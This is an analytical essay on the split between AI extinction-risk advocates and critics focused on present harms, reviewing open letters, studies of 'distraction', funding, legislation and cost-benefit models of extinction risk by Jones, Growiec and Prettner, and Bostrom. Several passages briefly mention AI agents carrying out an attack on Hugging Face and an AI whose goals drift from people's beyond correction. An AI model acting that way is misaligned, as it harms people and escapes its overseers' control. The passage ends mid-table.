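The dispute became public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or let machines flood them with propaganda.

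The first work cited in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a joint reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), writing that it addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, and asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

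The critics' word "none" was too strong, because the signatories had asked for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. The four critics even said they agreed with the watermarks. They made a better point about responsibility: the letter described an out-of-control race to build minds that nobody could control, but they saw decisions that companies were making for profit and that regulators could change.

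Mitchell also thought the letter served the supporters of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

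On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The statement mentioned no present harm, but in the press release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world was also grappling with malicious use and misinformation.

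### The critics' case

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied on the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do anything a rogue machine could do, and much sooner. They also noted that the executives who signed were best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen their position.

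Lazar and colleagues then argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was still far off, they said, harms already happening were more urgent. This argument leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes just as long to prepare for, and by late 2026 many forecasters thought the systems in question were close. Lazar and colleagues did leave room for preparation, since they wanted institutions that reduce present risks and could also respond to new ones.

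In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender described the people they thought the debate had hidden. These included people wrongly arrested because of faulty software, workers cheated of wages through management software, and people laid off and then rehired for less to correct a machine's output. Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that divided up the work of an attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The harms they listed do not depend on that claim, since a face-recognition program can lead police to jail the wrong person without being able to reason.

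Other critics questioned whose views got attention and which work got funding. A *Nature* editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that the industry's letters drew boundaries around who counts as an expert. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products.

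The ranking that critics objected to also appears in what companies promise to act on. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines the frameworks in which AI developers commit to safeguards once a system becomes dangerous enough. These mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few have a threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. Silva and Oduro also quote Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that machines overtaking people was a more serious threat than bias.

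This is a good case that companies find some warnings more convenient than others. A company loses nothing today by promising to control a machine it has not built, but an audit may force it to withdraw a current product. A convenient warning can still be true, though, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak about the danger. Present harms also might not have received more attention without the warnings about extinction. A company that cut its trust and safety team might have done so anyway to save money.

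### Four claims about distraction

"Distraction" can refer to at least four effects of talk about extinction:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Research effort: researchers study extinction who would otherwise have studied present harms.
- Money: donors, companies and governments spend less on present harms.
- Legislation: lawmakers pass weaker protections against present harms, or none.

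Each claim compares the actual world with one in which nobody had raised the alarm about extinction. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million on present harms in 2022 and $12 million in 2024. The alarm still held down its 2024 spending if the foundation would otherwise have spent $15 million that year. Rising totals therefore don't show that the alarm drew no money away from present harms.

Much of the argument about distraction is a disagreement about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will think some shift of resources away from present harms is right, while someone who puts it at one in a billion will think all of it is waste. Proof that resources had shifted would therefore not show that anyone had made a mistake.

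### Public concern

The best evidence on any of the four claims comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

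Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed two things, so they added separate questions about how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

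The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating. A dash means the published results include no figure. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if all were false.

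| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

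The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one figure in the last four rows is negative, though all of them should be if this worry distracted people from present harms. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes it seem more dangerous.

The one negative figure had a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the effect, which suggests that the effect was due to chance. But all its participants were American, so nobody has checked whether the fall was real among the British. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

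In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took "existential" literally, and it may mean that a ten-point scale is too coarse to compare bias with the end of humanity.

An experiment like this cannot show the effect of years of coverage. Participants read five headlines once and could rate both kinds of risk highly, but an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill to bring forward has to choose between them. Hoes made the suitably modest claim, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

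Google search data cover a longer period but are weaker evidence. An analyst who had worked in AI governance, and was closer to the extinction camp than to its critics, compared searches from January 2022 until late 2023. For most topics, including algorithmic bias, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and negative for copyright. The analyst named copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, and its margin of error excluded zero. All these estimates rest on the assumption that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted was false.

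### Research effort

Silva and Oduro, critics of AI safety, provide the best figures on research. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, which they defined narrowly as work on the misalignment, misuse or control of highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers, on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, and their number grew from 318 to 1,213 a year.

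The two fields together grew from about 5% of papers to about 12%, so safety gained its share from the rest of machine learning, not from ethics. Still, some of the new safety researchers might have chosen ethics if there had been fewer jobs and grants in safety. Safety also overtook ethics at the general conferences, with 6.4% of papers in 2025 compared with 4.2% for ethics.

Very little of the new safety research was about catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy systems. Nearly three quarters of the new research concerned the inner workings of models, attacks that test their safeguards, or training them to behave well. Conference papers probably understate the amount of research on catastrophe, because much of it comes out on laboratories' websites and in preprints. Even so, if talk of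 extinction drew people into the field, most of them studied present-day software.

The critics have stronger evidence for their claim about whose problems safety research covers. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several papers had found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. These were classified as ethics research, although they describe a safety measure causing harm. Part of the gap exists because the definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, and a paper may discuss race without mentioning it in the abstract. But it seems unlikely that either explains why no safety paper named Black communities.

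The two groups also rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and kept the 4,564 who had written at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category.

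Some of their other measures show a smaller divide. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

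Roytburg and Miller did not study citations, so the two groups may read each other's work more than they work together. Their findings also do not show that one field grew at the other's expense, since two fields can both grow while ignoring each other. The counts of papers suggest that both fields grew.

### Money

Grants to the critics' organisations grew after the 2023 letters. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable.

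The analyst who studied the Google searches also gathered these figures, which cover few donors. Grants can take many months to arrange, so foundations may have decided on some of the 2023 awards before the letters appeared. The figures make an immediate collapse in funding unlikely but provide little evidence about later years.

The sums are small beside Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put those commitments at $336 million and cite them as a sign of skewed priorities. Their source is a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, not the funder's accounts. The imbalance is real in any case, but it amounts to distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, and a donor persuaded by Bostrom might instead have funded pandemic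 prevention.

Public budgets are a more likely place to find a trade-off. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the same forum, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. A government that sets up a safety institute could have given the same money to the regulator that investigates discrimination. Lazar and Nelson mention the £100 million that Britain put into a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023. Testing the claim would require finding out what officials gave up to fund AI safety, and none of the evidence above shows this.

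### Legislation

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, after months of news coverage about extinction. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention. She called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, although introducing a bill takes little effort. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its gains on both kinds of harm were short-lived.

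The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to present harms. This division of work is reasonable, provided the other processes have comparable power and get comparable attention from ministers.

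In a speech timed to coincide with the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety as covering the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that even this speech tied policy too closely to the idea of safety. His objection shows why the claim about legislation is hard to test. A law against biased software can count as a victory for the critics or as evidence that they no longer control the terms used in the debate.

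Access to lawmakers is easier to document. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This supports the complaint about who is heard, but showing distraction would also require an example of a protection that the senators dropped or weakened as a result.

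### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch says it takes AI's long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. Loi and colleagues give three reasons. First, treating such AI as inevitable presents a political choice as a fact that everyone must plan around. Second, putting numbers on unprecedented events makes guesses look more precise than they are. Third, multiplying a small probability by an almost unlimited number of future people looks neutral but leaves no room for rights that nobody may trade away.

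They conclude that research on present harms and research on future harms could in principle inform each other, but that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists use this method. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's 2003 argument, but not of people who reach the same priority by counting only those alive today, or of a funder such as Coefficient Giving that does not rely on one moral outlook.

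Loi and colleagues are more persuasive when they describe a route to disaster that the usual models leave out. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, that weak democracies fail to cooperate, and that without cooperation countries cannot deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They concede that the idea needs empirical research. AlgorithmWatch studied election misinformation and found that chatbots' safeguards failed to protect regional candidates in Germany. If Loi and colleagues are right, this work also reduces existential risk a little.

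### Proposals to end the division

Several researchers had tried to end the division between the two camps before 2023. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the apparent gulf was a mistake because the issues are connected in many ways. Prunkl and Whittlestone showed that "near-term" and "long-term" have many meanings, and suggested that researchers say which one they intend instead of picking a camp.

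Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. This would remove the boundary between AI safety and work on present harms, so an audit of hiring software would qualify. However, a new definition would not by itself change what anyone studies, and Silva and Oduro's figure of zero would stay the same.

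Other proposals accept that the camps will go on disagreeing. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. One person might want companies to report accidents because a biased program denied her a loan, and another because small failures give warning of large ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,550 papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. They recommend that the two sides work together on these problems, but do not expect them to agree on values.

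This is the most practical of the proposals, because people can accept it without giving up their views about extinction or justice. But it works only where one measure serves both causes. A foundation that can hire only one person must still choose between someone who audits hiring software and someone who searches neural networks for hidden goals.

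## 2023 to 2026: Cost-benefit comparisons of growth, extinction risk and ordinary harms

A foundation choosing whether to fund an auditor of hiring software or a researcher who searches networks for hidden goals could compare them more easily if it measured the harms each one addresses in the same unit. Governments do this with cost-benefit analysis, which converts a policy's good and bad effects into money and adds them up. Since 2023 a few economists and philosophers have applied similar methods to AI, and their answers vary widely with their assumptions. Some assumptions imply that a planner should refuse even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction in return for the fastest growth in history, while others imply that the planner should accept a chance of up to 97%.

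### What a small risk is worth

Most of these calculations use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. The figure reflects what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, not what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

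Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to longtermism. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because a government that saw the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

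Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger on Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 5/9 × 1.85%, or roughly 1%, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

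AI accounts for a little over half of that 1%, and its share is the least reliable part of the estimate. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% as mass death, although it includes catastrophes that people would survive, which biases their figure upward. They also spread the risk evenly over a century, which probably biases it downward, at least for anyone who accepts the 2026 forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years.

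Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They advise longtermists to argue in politics for policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and to seek extras such as refuges only as far as living people are willing to pay for them. This is good political advice, since officials already use the method. The claim about risk is easier to check for pandemics than for AI, because a government can price protective equipment and prototype vaccines.

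### How much risk faster growth could justify

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a draft of an article he published in 2024, asked how long a planner who wants the greatest total welfare would keep using it. The planner carries on for another year as long as

annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

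Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly 6 times annual consumption of about $40,000. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to extra consumption, and the planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

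How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of the utility function), which economists summarise with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, which gives log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At a value of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If death has a utility of 0 and an average American's life today has a utility of 6, a tenfold rise in consumption lifts that 6 to 8.3 under log utility, which has no upper limit. With risk aversion of 2, the same rise lifts it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption could lift it above 7.

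The planner with log utility therefore keeps going for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction over that period is 1 in 3. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. With risk aversion of 3, the accepted risk is about 2%.

Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 2% × 6 = 12%. This is more than the 10% gain, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature.

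The result also depends on whose life the planner has in mind. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, that person expects to lose 5% and gain 10%. They would therefore want to go ahead where the average American would not, even if the two agreed on every fact about AI.

Jones then considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or works safely and permanently. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

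| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. But the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and under Jones's assumptions that growth halves AI's advantage, which reduces the justified risk to 7.1%.

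Longer lives change the answer much more than infinite wealth does, because they don't run into the upper limit on utility. The planner discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying, so a steady benefit of 1 a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50. With the lower death rate, the discount is 1.5% and the same benefit is worth about 67. The planner would accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, for the longer lives alone.

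Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner accepts. If AI only makes people richer, a planner who barely discounts the future accepts almost no risk, as a longtermist would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner in one of Jones's examples accepts a risk above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. Part of this effect comes from counting total welfare, since a lower death rate also means more people are alive at any one time.

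In both models, the planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. He left out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer.

### Why a similar calculation gives almost zero

A related calculation by Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, gave a far more cautious answer. ("p(doom)" is researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In one of their main cases, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, roughly the pace at which computing hardware has improved, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% with log utility (risk aversion of 1), 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. Growiec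 and Prettner consider risk aversion above 1 the most realistic and conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

With the same risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction, about 4,000 times as much as Growiec and Prettner's, even though it would gain slower growth. Both calculations use the same risk aversion, so the gap comes from how good each assumes life already is. Jones chose his scale to match the official value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption is just enough to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On this scale, with risk aversion of 2, people are already so close to the upper limit of utility that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. No government values life anywhere near that highly, so Jones's few per cent is the better guide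 for someone with risk aversion of 2. Log utility has no upper limit, and the two calculations give similar answers when they use it.

Growiec and Prettner also examined the possibility that an AI system might share people's goals at first but diverge from them generations later, when nobody can correct it. With risk aversion of 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if the extinction were at least 196 years away. This is equivalent to the planner's 0.28% limit on immediate risk, because at a discount rate of 3%, welfare 196 years from now counts for about 0.28% of welfare today. Anyone who finds it unacceptable to trade certain future extinction for growth therefore has a reason to reject the discount rate.

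### How much to spend on making AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it less dangerous. Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly because people cut back on economic activity to avoid catching the disease. Many AI experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 0.3%.

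The value of a statistical life implies even larger sums. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person each year. But the $100,000 covers the rest of a person's life, so a society could spread the spending over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5–10% of income a year.

That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for partial success, Jones compares the cost of slightly more safety spending with its benefit. Let *s* be the share of income that goes on safety and 1 − s the share that people consume. Spending 1% more on safety costs 1% of s. In return, the risk δ falls by a small fraction of itself. The elasticity η measures that fraction: if η is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, for instance from 1% to 0.9999%. Multiplying the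 fall in risk by V, the value of a remaining life in years of consumption, gives the benefit. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much as it gains:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Jones fills this in with values he regards as low, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Dividing a $10 million value of life by annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180 years of consumption.

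0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending on safety should then equal 1.8% of consumption, which is close to 1.8% of income. One per cent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026, a little over $1 billion, are less than a two-hundredth of that.

Jones also built a fuller model because the effectiveness of spending and the risk both change as spending rises. In its baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk roughly halves the best level of spending, to 8.3%. It is 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if the baseline also counts one future generation as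 large as the present one.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

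ξ × T × W < 1

T is the number of years available, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate. W is what people would pay, in years of output, to eliminate the removable risk. In the baseline, a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so W is 1% × ½ × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar saves about three dollars' worth of life. Society should spend nothing if spending were only a fifth as effective, which gives 0.6, or if the initial risk were 0.1%, which gives 0.3. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about a third of 1%.

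Only the value of life and the level of consumption come from official practice or statistics. The size of the risk, the part of it that money can remove, the effectiveness of spending and the time available are guesses. The 33.1% share of runs with no spending therefore reflects the ranges Jones chose, not the probability that safety spending is a waste. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk from 2% to 10%, that share fell to 12.8% and average spending rose to 20.7% of output.

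Effectiveness is the input that most needs evidence. No country has spent even 1% of its output on AI safety, so nobody has observed what spending 15.8% would achieve. A research field of a few thousand people could not usefully spend trillions of dollars in its first year. But a government could give up a great deal of output without hiring anyone by slowing the release of new systems, and this would be the same kind of cost as the output lost in the pandemic. Jones's result strongly supports spending much more than the world does now, but gives only weak support for any particular percentage.

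### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" put safety far ahead of speed. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by counting only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

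He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as about 97%.

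Almost all of that tolerance comes from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting also lowers the limit, because most of the extra years are centuries away. The table applies Bostrom's method to three assumptions about medicine, with and without the 3% annual discount rate that he uses in several of his models. The last row is an invented case in which a launch that kills nobody has only a 1 in 10 chance of curing ageing.

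| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% |

Even 7% is a higher risk than most people would accept from a new technology. But it is less than a tenth of the headline figure, and it results from modest changes.

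The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to wait. Bostrom adds it by letting safety research cut the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at 2.5% a year. Without discounting, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

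With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and the launch then carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. In the first year of waiting, research removes five percentage points of risk while 2.5% of people die. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year removes less than two points, and about as many lives are lost by waiting as are saved. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting, and the formula's best delay is zero. If it removes 90% a year, most of the risk is gone quickly and the best delay is under two years. Discounting at 3% lengthens the nine-year delay to about eleven.

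Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, developers would not fix a release date in advance, but would release the system early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

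### Consent, future people and assumed cures

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports his objection, because a surgeon asks the patient first, and a patient who accepts the risk does not impose it on anyone else.

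Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He expects that the average person would reject as absurd even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and he includes a version of the calculation in which later years count for less. That version gives somewhat longer delays, but it reduces the value of later years only mildly and does not overturn his main result. Neither writer offers survey evidence on whether people would accept the trade.

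Excluding future people affects the result more. If living people value the survival of later generations as much as another 14,000 years of life each, extinction destroys that value as well, and the condition becomes (1 − x) × (1,400 + 14,000) > 40 + 14,000. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 9%. Bostrom says he has set future generations aside for later work. Häggström thinks this lets him spread a reckless conclusion while disowning it. Bostrom's title states the restriction to existing people, but a policymaker who remembers only the 97% will miss it.

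In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, his simple test would approve a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. Most people would regard that as mass murder for the benefit of a minority. A total of life-years doesn't show who gets them, which would matter in practice if only rich countries could afford the treatments.

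Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would produce the cures. He gives reasons to expect it to speed up medicine, but no evidence that it could stop ageing within the lifetimes of people who are now old. He also compares it mainly with a world in which medicine does not advance. If ordinary research or narrower AI tools would deliver the same treatments 30 years later, many people alive today could have them without the risk of building superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies from another source would justify waiting longer.

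His paper does rebut one common argument. People who call any risk of extinction unacceptable often treat delay as harmless, but it harms someone who is dying of cancer.

### Job loss and extinction in the same sum

None of these papers directly compares extinction with the harms that occupy most regulators. A simple version is possible with the value of a statistical life. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI will cost American workers $6 trillion in earnings over the next two decades. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, come to $3,400 trillion. The job losses are then as bad as an extinction risk of

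$6 trillion ÷ $3,400 trillion = 0.18%

which is the equivalent of 600,000 expected deaths. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction above 0.18% must, on these figures, regard it as the larger problem. At 1%, it is worth $34 trillion, nearly six times the labour-market loss.

The larger problem is not always the better place to spend money. The table compares programmes that each cost $100 billion, using invented figures for the share of harm each one prevents.

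| Programme | Size of the harm | Share prevented | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | $6 trillion | 5% | $300 billion | $3.00 |
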